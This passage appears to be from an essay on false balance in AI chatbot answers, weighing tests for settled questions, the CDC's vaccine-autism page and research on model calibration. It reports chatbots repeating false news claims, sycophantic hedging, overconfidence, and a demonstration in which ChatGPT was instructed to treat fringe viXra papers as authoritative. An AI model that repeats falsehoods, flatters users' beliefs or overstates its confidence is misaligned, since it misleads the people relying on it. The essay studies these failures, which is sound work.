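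The difference suggests that chatbots are most likely to give falsely balanced answers where their developers see little harm in it. Kennedy's death is an old subject, many Americans believe there was a conspiracy, and speculation about it seems harmless. Vaccines are closer to the subjects that developers treat with care. The audit shows that large commercial systems can produce false balance, but the chatbots it tested are now several generations old, so it doesn't show how often current ones do.

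OpenAI's notes suggest that its models have both hedged too much and sounded too certain. When it updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, OpenAI wrote that the new version reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". A dead end may be a refusal. Needless caveats can make a settled question sound open, and overly declarative phrasing can do the opposite. OpenAI evidently considered all three common enough to fix, though the notes give no rates and don't separate disputed questions from ordinary ones.

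OpenAI also released a set of tests in March 2026 that covers as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible with a small number of examples. It reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, which is some evidence that newer models follow the rules on objectivity better. But a few examples per rule cannot show how often a model breaks it, and OpenAI wrote both the rules and the tests. OpenAI describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of its models' current behavior, and lists several reasons why training can miss it. For instance, a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong answers in new situations.

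Refusals are easier to count, and they have become much rarer. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly asked ten leading chatbots about false claims circulating in the news. In August 2024 they declined to answer 31 percent of the time and repeated the false claim 18 percent of the time. A year later they never declined, but they repeated the false claim 35 percent of the time. Correct rebuttals rose from 51 to 65 percent. During that year, many chatbots gained the ability to search the web, which gave them access to sites that spread propaganda.

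Defenders of neutrality can use these figures. Refusals fell by 31 percentage points, and 17 of those points went to false answers and only 14 to correct ones. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −*k* and silence −*w*, as in the earlier calculation, the average score improved only if

0.14 + 0.31*w* > 0.17*k*.

If silence does no harm, the change made things worse if a wrong answer does more than about 0.82 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If silence does as much harm as a right answer does good, that threshold rises to about 2.6 times. Many people would put the harm of repeating a false news story higher than that.

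The figures probably exaggerate how often ordinary users received false answers, because some of NewsGuard's prompts imitated people who wanted to spread the claim. The claims also came from news stories, where false reports can appear before reliable ones and a chatbot that searches the web may find little else. Declining to answer, or saying that nobody has confirmed the story, is often right then. A parent's question about the MMR vaccine is different, because the large studies were published years ago and a chatbot can find them easily.

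## Who decides which questions are settled

Every position in this debate requires a judgement about how unequal the evidence on a question is, as does testing an answer for false balance. Defenders of neutrality have to say which questions call for it, since almost none of them want a chatbot to be neutral about whether the Earth is round, and critics of false balance have to say when balance is fair. Whoever decides may treat an open question as settled, as Facebook did when it removed claims that Covid-19 was man-made, or treat a settled question as open.

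Researchers who grade AI answers also have to decide which questions are settled. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In one of its worked examples, a user who has read that vaccines cause autism asks for the mechanism. The researchers class a response that calls the science "complex and still debated" as clearly sycophantic, and one that reports the consensus against a link as well calibrated. Both grades assume that the question is settled. A grader who thought public controversy made it open could have defended the first response.

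### Four ways to draw the line

The simplest test is whether the public disagrees. A developer can apply it without having an opinion on the subject, which leaves little room for the developer's bias. A poll also shows which doubts users are likely to have. KFF (2026) asked 2,480 American adults in May about the claim that MMR vaccines have been proved to cause autism. Two-thirds had heard it. Fewer than one in ten called it definitely true, but at least half said only that it was "probably" true or "probably" false. The test would wrongly classify the MMR question as open. Most of these people have never read the studies, so their uncertainty is little evidence of what the studies found.

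A developer could instead ask whether experts agree. Timothy Caulfield, a professor at the University of Alberta, argues for this in Healthy Debate's *Is bothsidesism killing us?* He accepts that a consensus can change, but points out that nobody would choose an airline whose planes were designed without regard to it. He answers the objection that plate tectonics and the bacterial cause of ulcers were once fringe ideas by saying that their supporters argued for them at scientific venues and the data then supported them.

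That answer explains well how science corrects itself, but a chatbot has to answer questions in the meantime. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. A system that followed expert agreement in 1950 would have told people that continents don't move. Geologists reasonably objected that Wegener had no workable account of what moved the continents, but he did have matching fossils and coastlines, so the objection justified doubt rather than a flat denial.

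Expert agreement is also hard for non-experts to judge. Caulfield cites a Czech study in which 90 percent of the public underestimated how much doctors trusted the Covid-19 vaccines. A team at Durham University is trying to measure scientific consensus directly, but anyone who runs such a survey has to choose whom to ask. On the origin of SARS-CoV-2, virologists and specialists in laboratory safety might give different answers.

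If a chatbot company relies on official findings, it doesn't have to choose the specialists, because a public body has already done so. A public body can also obtain data that the company cannot, publish its reasons, and answer to governments. But relying on official findings would have given the wrong answer in March 2020, when WHO denied that COVID-19 was airborne. Public bodies can also contradict each other, and this test gives no way to choose between them.

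The last option is to look at the evidence itself, regardless of who accepts it. Polls, expert surveys and official reports are useful only insofar as they follow the evidence, the argument goes, so the evidence should take priority when they conflict with it. But good evidence can mislead. In 1960 the most impressive study of stomach bacteria was Palmer's, which had found none. More recently, a 2010 study reported more autism among boys vaccinated against hepatitis B, and the CDC says that a 2014 government review judged the study reliable. NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reports that the publisher retracted the study in May 2026 because a statistical reviewer had found "fundamental methodological flaws".

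Expert agreement, official findings and public opinion are ways of estimating how strong the evidence is without reading every study, rather than rival definitions of a settled question. Public opinion is much less reliable than the other two. The fourth test, the evidence itself, is right in principle, but it leaves open who should assess the evidence.

### What teachers should treat as open

Teachers face the same choice, and philosophers of education have argued about it for decades. Michael Hand calls teaching "directive" when the teacher endorses an answer and "non-directive" when the teacher stays neutral. According to the study guide *Reading Task Controversial Issue* (2026), he compares three criteria for choosing between them, which he calls behavioural, epistemic and political.

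Under the behavioural criterion, an issue is controversial if people disagree about it. Robert Dearden objected in 1981 that any group could then make a matter controversial simply by asserting the opposite, however ignorant or self-interested the group was. Cigarette companies did much the same. Dearden proposed that a matter is controversial only if people can hold contrary views on it without being unreasonable, given the knowledge and standards of their time. Hand defended this as the epistemic criterion in 2008 and answers its critics again in *Revisited* (2026).

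He starts from the premise that the purpose of education is to teach people to think rationally. Rational people fit their beliefs to the evidence. A teacher therefore gives pupils a false idea of how strong the evidence is by presenting a well-supported conclusion as one option among several, or a guess as established.

Supporters of a political criterion worry about the state's power over pupils, who have to attend school. Because citizens of a liberal state hold very different moral views, these supporters argue that teachers should endorse only the values citizens share. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, in *The Political Classroom* (2015), also want classes to discuss policy questions that are being debated in legislatures, courts and political movements. That is sensible for questions such as whether to raise the minimum wage, which pupils will have to settle with fellow citizens who disagree.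 But it is a poor guide to factual questions, since a Senate debate about whether a vaccine causes autism has no effect on whether it does.

According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, the philosopher Emily Robertson distinguishes disagreements between experts and the public from disagreements among experts alone. The MMR dispute is mostly of the first kind. Economists also disagree among themselves about the minimum wage, so a neutral answer there hides much less.

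Deciding that a question is settled doesn't fully determine how to teach it. Warnick and Smith, in *The Controversy Over Controversies*, argue that learning to be rational has several dimensions, so teachers need more flexibility than the epistemic criterion gives them. They add a category called "soft-directive" teaching. A chatbot could do something similar by telling a parent that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism, then going through the best argument that it does so the parent can see where that argument fails.

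The comparison with teachers has limits. *What is a controversial issue?* (2012) notes that teachers are professionally accountable for deciding what is controversial, and a parent who objects knows which teacher to complain to. But adults choose to ask a chatbot and can stop, so the worry about captive pupils applies less to them.

### When a disagreement should lower confidence

Suppose two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One works out that each share is $43, the other $45. Neither has reason to think the other is more likely to have made a mistake, so both should become much less sure of their answers. The philosopher David Christensen used this example in 2007 to support what Adam Elga called the equal-weight view, which holds that people should give the opinion of a peer, someone as well informed and reliable on the question as they are, as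 much weight as their own.

Thomas Kelly replied that the evidence has to count as well as the opinions. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 20 percent likely. One person reads it correctly and says 20 percent, while an equally able peer misreads it and says 80. If each gives both opinions equal weight, both move to 50, even though one of them was right. Kelly thinks that person should end up closer to 20. Defenders of equal weight answer that neither person can tell from their own perspective who made the mistake. For an AI system, Kelly's reply is a reason to examine the studies as well as count the experts.

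Both sides agree that equal weight is only for peers, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose two people answer a yes-or-no question independently, with no reason beforehand to favour either answer. One is right with probability *r*₁ and the other with probability *r*₂. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the first is

*r*₁(1 − *r*₂) / [*r*₁(1 − *r*₂) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₁)].

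If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question and each is right 90 percent of the time, each has a 50 percent chance of being right, as the equal-weight view says. If the first is right 95 percent of the time and the second 60 percent, the disagreement should lower the first person's confidence only from 95 to about 93 percent. A falsely balanced answer treats the two as equally reliable and leaves the reader 50 percent confident in either view.

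The opposite mistake is just as bad. Suppose the dissenter is also right 95 percent of the time, but everyone thinks the figure is 60 percent. The other side then has a 50 percent chance of being right, but people will put it at 93 percent. On the Brier scale, each mistake adds about 0.18 to the average penalty. Marshall and Warren's critics underrated them in this way. In 1982 Marshall was still training as a physician and Warren was a hospital pathologist, so anyone ranking people by seniority would have trusted the professors of gastroenterology instead.

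Christensen argues that people should judge a dissenter's reliability on grounds independent of the dispute. Dismissing a scientist as unreliable because she doubts a vaccine is circular. *The Lancet* had independent grounds when it retracted Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on the MMR vaccine, which had made false statements about how the children were chosen. But such grounds can be hard to find. Elga notes that opponents in a dispute like the one over abortion disagree about so many related matters that neither side has much reason to regard the other as peers. Committed vaccine sceptics and paediatricians are in a similar position, since they also disagree about which journals and agencies to trust.

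Even among true peers, the equal-weight view gives equal weight to each person rather than each side. For the carbon tax in Koehler's experiment, that means a ratio of 93 to 2, whereas quoting one economist from each side suggests 1 to 1. The larger group may deserve somewhat less weight than its numbers imply, because its members are not fully independent, but the equal-weight view does not support giving both sides equal space.

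### Wikipedia's rule for editors who are not experts

Wikipedia's volunteer editors, most of whom aren't experts, decide every day which questions to treat as settled. Its neutrality policy requires them to give each significant view "due weight", meaning coverage in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. The policy explicitly excludes a view's popularity among editors or the general public. Co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested that an editor should easily find a majority expert view in standard reference works, and should be able to name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. He suggested leaving out a view with hardly any supporters, whether or not it is true, except perhaps in an article of its own. The main article on the Earth therefore doesn't debate whether the planet is flat.

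The rule works because people who disagree about vaccines can still agree about what a textbook says. For medical claims, Wikipedia also tells editors to prefer research reviews to single studies, so editors can't reverse an article's conclusion by citing one surprising result. Anyone can read the editors' arguments and the earlier versions of a page.

The rule also makes Wikipedia slow to accept a correct minority view, as the historian Timothy Messer-Kruse found when he tried to correct its article on the Haymarket trial. A Chicago court had convicted eight anarchists after someone threw a bomb at police in 1886. The article said the prosecution had offered no evidence connecting the defendants with the bombing, but Messer-Kruse had studied the trial records and knew this was false. Editors removed his corrections because most published histories said otherwise. He wrote in 2012 that publishing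 his own book had not been enough, since one book was still a minority view.

A rule about reliable sources also depends on the people who apply it. For about a decade, a small group of nationalist administrators dominated the Croatian-language Wikipedia, which played down the crimes of Croatia's wartime fascist regime. A 2021 report for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the encyclopaedia, documented the takeover.

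An AI developer could tell a model to follow Wikipedia's due weight policy, and OpenAI's instruction to allocate attention by "acceptance and evidential support" comes close to this. But the developer would also need a list of reliable sources, like the one Wikipedia's editors argue over in public.

### Can a model tell fringe science from mainstream science?

A system that weighs evidence for itself has to judge which papers to take seriously. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that scientists learn to do this through years of contact with other scientists, which language models have never had.

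The team demonstrated the danger with papers from viXra, an online archive of alternative science whose authors usually know how to write like professional physicists. Experts chose ten papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant, a number that governs the strength of electromagnetic forces and that no accepted theory predicts. The team uploaded each set to a customised version of ChatGPT and told it to treat the papers as authoritative, not compare them with mainstream work, and leave out references that led back to viXra.

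Two experts then gave the answers to eleven questions marks out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, scored between 6 and 10, and the customised versions scored between 0 and 2. For instance, when asked whether the fine-structure constant follows from the best way of packing objects together, ordinary ChatGPT said this had no theoretical basis. The customised version said yes and described several models. The team members who were not physicists could not have told which answer was wrong without help.

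Choosing the papers for the demonstration took about ten hours per subject, and nobody had to retrain the model. A business or an activist group could do the same and offer the result to the public as an ordinary assistant.

However, the experiment doesn't test whether a model can recognise fringe science, because the customised versions had instructions not to try. The ordinary model's answers are better evidence, and they are fairly encouraging, since it rejected every fringe derivation it was asked about. One of its two lowest marks came on an open question, whether a deeper law explains the constant. The expert answer was that nobody knows yet, but ChatGPT's was that such an explanation was likely. One expert gave this answer 6 and the other 10.

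Collins and colleagues have a less flattering explanation for the model's success. Mainstream science dominates what people write online about technical subjects, so a model that repeats common statements will usually be right. If the model does only that, it is in effect applying the expert-agreement test, and only on subjects where experts do most of the writing. Many non-experts also write about vaccines. The team warns that a shift in online discussion could change a model's answers even if nobody tampered with the model.

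They also asked several models to write up an imaginary discovery involving a neutron star ten times as heavy as the Sun. Only one or two detected the false premise, which is that neutron stars can be that heavy, when their limit is not much more than about 2.5 times the Sun's mass. This raises concern about how models handle questions with a false premise, though few members of the public would ask this one, and newer models may do better.

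Researchers could test the ability by removing author and journal names from mainstream and fringe papers and asking a model to sort them by the quality of their evidence. The test would also need dissenting papers that later proved right but were published too recently for the model to have learned the outcome. A model that rejected those along with the fringe papers would be judging papers by their orthodoxy rather than their evidence.

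### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until 19 November 2025, the CDC said on its website that studies had shown "no link" between vaccines and autism, according to CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. That day, the agency replaced the page with one arguing that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". It kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk. A footnote said the heading remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and physician who had voted to confirm Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary.

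Studies have not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism, but that is very weak evidence for one. Evidence favours a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. No study can exclude an effect of every possible size, so people could say "not ruled out" whether or not vaccines cause autism. *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* reports a comment by David Mandell, a psychiatry professor, that nobody has proved that driving during pregnancy doesn't cause autism either.

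A study that looks for a link and doesn't find one is much more informative. Suppose a study has a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubled risk and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the vaccine has no effect. Finding nothing is 10 percent likely if the risk is doubled and 95 percent likely if there is no effect, so the result reduces the odds of a doubled risk, relative to no effect, by a factor of 9.5. Two such results from studies with unrelated flaws reduce the odds by a factor of about 90. They do little to exclude a tiny effect, which the studies would probably miss.

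"Not ruled out" is useful when a question has hardly been studied. It would have been the right thing to say about airborne spread of Covid-19 in March 2020. It is less useful for a link between vaccines and autism, because researchers have studied that question for more than 25 years.

The CDC's better argument is that nobody has individually ruled out each of seven vaccines given before the age of one as a cause of autism. FactCheck.org replies that researchers have studied most of them in some way, though not always individually, by testing specific suspicions about a mercury-based preservative, aluminium, or too many vaccines at once. The MMR vaccine isn't among the seven, since American children normally get it after their first birthday. A parent who asks about MMR could easily mistake the CDC's doubt about other vaccines for doubt about that one.

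The page also reported selectively on studies that had looked for a link. Hviid's team examined aluminium from vaccines in more than 1.2 million Danish children and found no association with autism, but the CDC highlighted results from two of the study's 15 supplementary figures and tables. The secondary analyses included over 540 comparisons, so at the usual 5 percent threshold, about 27 would look significant by chance even if aluminium had no effect.

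Each of the four tests would have given an AI system something different to say after the change:

| Test | Does the MMR vaccine cause autism? | Do vaccines given in infancy cause autism? |
|---|---|---|
| Public disagreement | Opinions differ | Opinions differ |
| Expert agreement | No | No |
| Official findings | No, though the CDC criticises the studies | WHO finds no causal link; the CDC says studies have not ruled one out |
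| State of the evidence | No, with high confidence | There is no good evidence that they do, though researchers have studied some vaccines less directly |

The official test gives the least stable answer. A system that followed the CDC would have said "no link" between vaccines and autism on 18 November and "not ruled out" two days later, without any new study. Kennedy said he had personally ordered the change, and the CDC's own developmental disability group had no say in it, according to KFF Health News' *What To Know About the CDC's Baseless New Guidance on Autism*. The health department defended the new wording as a commitment to "gold standard science", but its spokesman did not respond when reporters asked for a specific study showing a link.

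A system that followed WHO instead would have had a consistent answer. In December 2025, WHO's vaccine safety committee reaffirmed its conclusions of 2002, 2004 and 2012 and also found no association for aluminium, CIDRAP reports. But choosing WHO over the CDC because WHO is right about vaccines still relies on the evidence test. The CDC reversed its conclusion without new evidence and without asking its own specialists. That is a better reason to discount the change, because somebody with no view on vaccines could accept it.

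Many Americans seem to have discounted it. Soon after the change, researchers asked 1,006 adults whom they would believe if the CDC and the American Medical Association (AMA) gave conflicting advice. According to TribLive, 35 percent chose the AMA and 16 percent chose the CDC.

The next revision also had a political cause. In July 2026, while Cassidy was holding up the confirmation of a new CDC director, the agency removed the footnote about him. KQ2 quotes the replacement: "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism." The health department also promised to update the page as reliable new evidence appeared. Cassidy called the edit a sign of good faith, but CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee* reports that the page still said studies had not ruled out a link. It also still cited the retracted hepatitis B study. Owermohle's *White House nominee for CDC director advances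 to full Senate vote* reports that Cassidy said on 30 July that the administration was committed to removing more misinformation from the page.

Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that the research Kennedy commissioned into a link between vaccines and autism had produced no evidence of one by mid-August. If he publishes a study, an AI system should not dismiss it because of who paid for it, or reopen the question because a government department issued it. It should check how the researchers chose the children, how many comparisons they made and whether other teams get the same result. Until then, it could tell the parent: "No. The CDC says on its website that studies have not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism, but that wording did not come from any new finding, and the large studies of the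 MMR vaccine have found no link."

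## Whether AI verdicts can be calibrated and corrected in practice

The answer suggested for the parent expresses high confidence, and it would have to change if Kennedy's researchers found strong evidence of a link. The third view therefore requires that AI verdicts be calibrated and can be revised in practice. Researchers have measured models' confidence many times in the past two years, but almost always on questions with known answers. They know less about how well corrections work.

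### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually ask a model for an answer and the probability that it is right, as in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026). They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, then compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The table gives an invented example with 200 answers.

| Average stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
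|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% | 10 points |
| 75% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0 points |
| 55% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Here it is (100 × 10 + 60 × 0 + 40 × 5) / 200, or 6 percentage points. This system is overconfident in the answers it sounds surest about, which are the ones people are most likely to act on.

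The system could reduce its calibration error to zero by stating 77 percent confidence, its overall accuracy, in every answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that its stated confidence would then be uninformative. Researchers therefore also report the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that stated confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and a score of 1 means that every right answer has a higher stated confidence than every wrong one.

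### What a model's stated confidence is worth

Most recent tests have found overconfidence, but models differ a great deal. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 leading models using the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than the baseline for calibrated random guessing despite giving reasonably accurate answers. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be better calibrated.

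*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98 percent confident on average and right about 82 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the ordinary version of the test and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. Language models can evidently avoid overconfidence, at least on questions like these.

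Calibration errors are much larger on very hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. In February 2026, the three most accurate models listed on the *Humanity's Last Exam* page of Kris Yotam's wiki answered 32 to 46 percent correctly, with calibration errors of 46 to 50 percent. A test of unusually difficult questions will make almost any model look overconfident, so these figures are weak evidence of how well calibrated a model is on a parent's question about vaccines.

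Research mathematics gave an even more extreme result. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open problems in geometric analysis for which it estimated at least a 50 percent chance of success. Its estimates averaged 61.7 percent, but it succeeded 10.3 percent of the time. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that an estimate of 50 percent on every problem would have scored.

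Part of that gap comes from how the model chose the problems. Any set of estimates contains some that are too high and some that are too low, and picking only the high ones collects a disproportionate share of the overestimates. The same thing would happen if a developer let a system give verdicts only above some level of stated confidence. Those verdicts would be less reliable than one would expect from the system's overall record, so the developer would have to measure their accuracy separately.

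A model's stated confidence sometimes contains no useful information. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models had to judge the age of an answer's author. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so a figure of 90 percent mostly reflected which model had produced it. The task is unusual, and models may judge their own accuracy better on subjects they know well.

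Training is a likely cause. The same paper cites a finding by Xie and colleagues that models trained to imitate examples tend towards calibrated confidence, whereas training that rewards successful answers makes them overconfident. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more self-consistent, also cites evidence that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of tests that reward guessing, and suggests that developers could reduce overconfidence by rewarding models for admitting uncertainty.

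### Forecasting

Forecasting is a better test of the third view because nobody knows the answer when the system states its probability, and the answer becomes known later. Metaculus runs forecasting tournaments between AI bots and professional human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93 percent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

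That result doesn't prove the teams equal. The gap was almost as small in spring 2026, at 1.25 points over 99 questions, and Metaculus warned against calling that a tie because the margin of error ran from a bot lead of 2.37 points to a human lead of 4.87. In the summer tournament, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. But in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a separate comparison, concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems are probably level with people who have long records of unusually accurate forecasts.

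Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company, which forecasts for clients and so competes with the bots, argues that an AI system anchored to market prices will follow the market even when the market overreacts to news. It also points out that Metaculus asks only short-term questions.

Even so, AI systems can now put sensible probabilities on uncertain questions. The tournament bots have more help than an ordinary chatbot, though. The builder of the spring tournament's winning bot says it runs several research processes at once, uses more than one model and combines the results of repeated runs, whereas a parent who types a question into a phone usually gets the result of one run.

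### Questions without an answer key

One question in the spring tournament asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. It has a precise meaning, a deadline and a published count. "Does raising the minimum wage reduce employment?" has none of these. Someone would first have to specify how large a rise, whose jobs and over how many years, and even then no official would announce the answer on a set date. Forecasters learn from dozens of resolved questions each season, but there may never be a result that shows whether an AI system's answers about the minimum wage were right.

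*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automated grading, suggests that calibration can worsen when the answer key is doubtful. Three small models made scoring decisions that human annotators had also made. Claude Haiku's calibration error was about 5 points where the annotators were unanimous and about 21 where they had split two to one. Gemini Lite's rose from about 7 points to 37. On the split decisions, Gemini Lite's confidence was also almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

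The researchers treated the majority's decision as correct, but when trained annotators disagree, the majority may be wrong and a model's doubt may be justified. A large calibration error on a contested question can therefore come from a poor model or a poor answer key, and the figures alone can't show which. Even experts' answer keys contain mistakes. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30 percent of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam could be wrong.

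A good overall record can also hide poor performance on contested questions. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers at 95 percent confidence and gets 950 right, so that it is perfectly calibrated overall. If 50 of the questions were contested, it could have answered only 30 of those correctly, or 60 percent, and 920 of the other 950. The contested questions are too few to affect the average much, but they are the ones on which people disagree about whether AI should give verdicts.

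Researchers could get around part of this problem by asking AI systems to forecast the results of studies not yet published. A system could state the chance that the next large study of the MMR vaccine will find a higher rate of autism, or that employment will fall by a given amount after the next state raises its minimum wage. These forecasts would build a record on the contested subjects themselves. They would not fully solve the problem, because when researchers share a mistake, predicting their findings is different from knowing the truth. In 1960, for example, a good forecaster could have correctly predicted that the next review of stomach ulcers would blame acid, even though bacteria cause many ulcers.

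### Getting the same answer twice

A system can't have a single, well-founded confidence in a claim if its answer depends on the wording of the question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in groups of four, with variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right on every attempt at every variant.

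These models are probably more reliable on the MMR question than the exam suggests. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting the mugs in a picture. But the wording of a disputed question often reveals what the user believes, and a model trained to please people may vary its answer accordingly.

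Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers questions closer to public controversy. The British fact-checking charity asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects including voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, their answers to the same question changed materially over time.

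An evaluator can use a system's inconsistency to set an upper limit on its accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions, each asked in two wordings that should get the same answer. If it contradicts itself on 20 of them, one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. At least 20 of its 200 answers are therefore wrong, so its accuracy is at most 90 percent. If its average confidence is 95 percent, it is overconfident by at least five percentage points. In general, when a share *d* of the pairs are contradictory, accuracy is at most 1 − *d*/2.

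This makes rewording one of the few useful tests of confidence on contested questions, although passing it doesn't show that a system is reliable, since one that gives the same wrong answer every time would also pass. A partial remedy, which the forecasting bots already use, is to average the answers across wordings. If a system gives a claim a 90 percent probability in one wording and 50 percent in another, answering 70 percent both times would lower its Brier penalty by 0.04, whether the claim is true or false.

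Some developers estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and measuring how often the answers agree. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that such methods break down when a question has several correct answers, because a model that alternates between them looks unsure even if it isn't. For example, a model asked what causes stomach ulcers might answer bacteria one time and some painkillers the next, and both answers are correct.

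### What readers make of stated confidence

Even a well-calibrated statement helps only if readers understand it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each one was to be right. People overestimated the answers' accuracy, and longer explanations increased their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

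This is encouraging for the third view because it means readers do not simply ignore a hedge. But the questions were general-knowledge and exam questions on which few people hold strong opinions. A parent who is already sure about the MMR vaccine may treat "probably" differently.

The IPCC has tried for years to standardise words for probability. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90, and "extremely likely", which the BBC's briefing quoted, at least 95. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how good the evidence is and how much experts agree.

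The public tends to read the IPCC's probability phrases as weaker than intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, had people read sentences from the reports and estimate the probabilities. Their estimates were generally closer to 50 percent than the official definitions allow, even when they could consult those definitions. A 2014 study in 24 countries, also led by Budescu, found the same pattern, but people came closer to the intended meaning when each phrase appeared with its numerical range beside it.

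A long, fluent explanation can make readers trust a doubtful answer too much, while a phrase like "very unlikely" can make a settled question seem open. If a chatbot tells a parent that the MMR vaccine is "very unlikely" to cause autism, the parent may think there is a real chance that it does. A plain "no", followed by the size of the studies, would give a more accurate impression.

Adding a number to the phrase helps, but *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that users may trust a precise figure too much, even when the system is well calibrated on average. It also warns that the stated confidence may be a learned way of talking rather than a reflection of the model's uncertainty. "Roughly three in four" is safer than "73.6 percent", which implies a precision that no system has on a contested question.

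### How an answer changes, and where an old claim survives

A discredited claim can survive in many places. In July 2026, a CDC page was still citing a hepatitis B study that its publisher had retracted in May. A chatbot that searches the web could find the retraction the day it was issued, but it could also find the CDC page and repeat the study's claim instead.

Searching is the fastest way to change an AI's answer, and its value depends on what the search finds. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models relying on what they had learned in training were poor at judging whether claims were true. Extra reasoning helped very little, and reasoning and web search together were not enough. Giving the models high-quality evidence that someone had already selected did help, but this leaves the problem of judging what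 is true to whoever selects the evidence.

Search can also introduce false balance. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) describes chatbots that gave equal weight to authoritative fact checks and hoax sites. Even when a system finds the new fact, it can fail to draw the obvious conclusion. In a BBC study, Microsoft's Copilot correctly gave the date of Pope Francis's death while still describing him as the current pope, according to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*.

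Developers can also change an answer by editing the system prompt. This takes effect at once, as xAI's overnight changes to Grok showed, but an instruction can correct only mistakes that someone has noticed and considered worth the space in the prompt. It may also not apply to products that other businesses build on the same model.

Errors that a model learned in training are the hardest to correct. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 well-known retracted articles. They wrongly classified the article as not retracted in 82, 84 and 88 percent of cases. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, the reasons it gave were often wrong. In a comparison set of 34,070 articles, the models very rarely classified a sound article as retracted.

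Those figures also show why ordinary accuracy tests would miss the problem. Retractions are so rare that a model that always answered "not retracted" would be right about more than 99 percent of the articles in Thelwall's two sets combined. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) examines whether developers can remove a specific claim from a model, and gives an example in which the small model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct kept giving confident answers based on invalidated research. Removal is difficult partly because later papers, news stories and web pages repeat the retracted claim, and most of them never carry a notice.

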